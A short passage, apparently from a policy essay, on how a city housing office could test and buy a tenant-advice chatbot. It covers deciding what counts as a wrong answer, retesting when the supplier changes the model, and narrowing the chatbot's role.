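The office first has to agree on what counts as a bad answer. For example, if a tenant's eligibility is unclear, the chatbot could encourage her to apply and risk disappointing her, or warn her that she may not qualify and risk putting her off applying. Neither the supplier nor an AI expert can settle this. Housing advisers and tenants should help write the rule, since they know what happens after each kind of mistake.

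Several cities could share the cost of writing attacks, but each would need its own verdicts if its rent rules differed. The office would also have to retest whenever the supplier changed the model, so the contract should require advance notice. If the supplier refused, an older or less capable model that stayed the same might be the better purchase. If the office couldn't afford both the tests and the staff to check real conversations, it could limit the chatbot to finding the right form and leave questions about eligibility to its staff.
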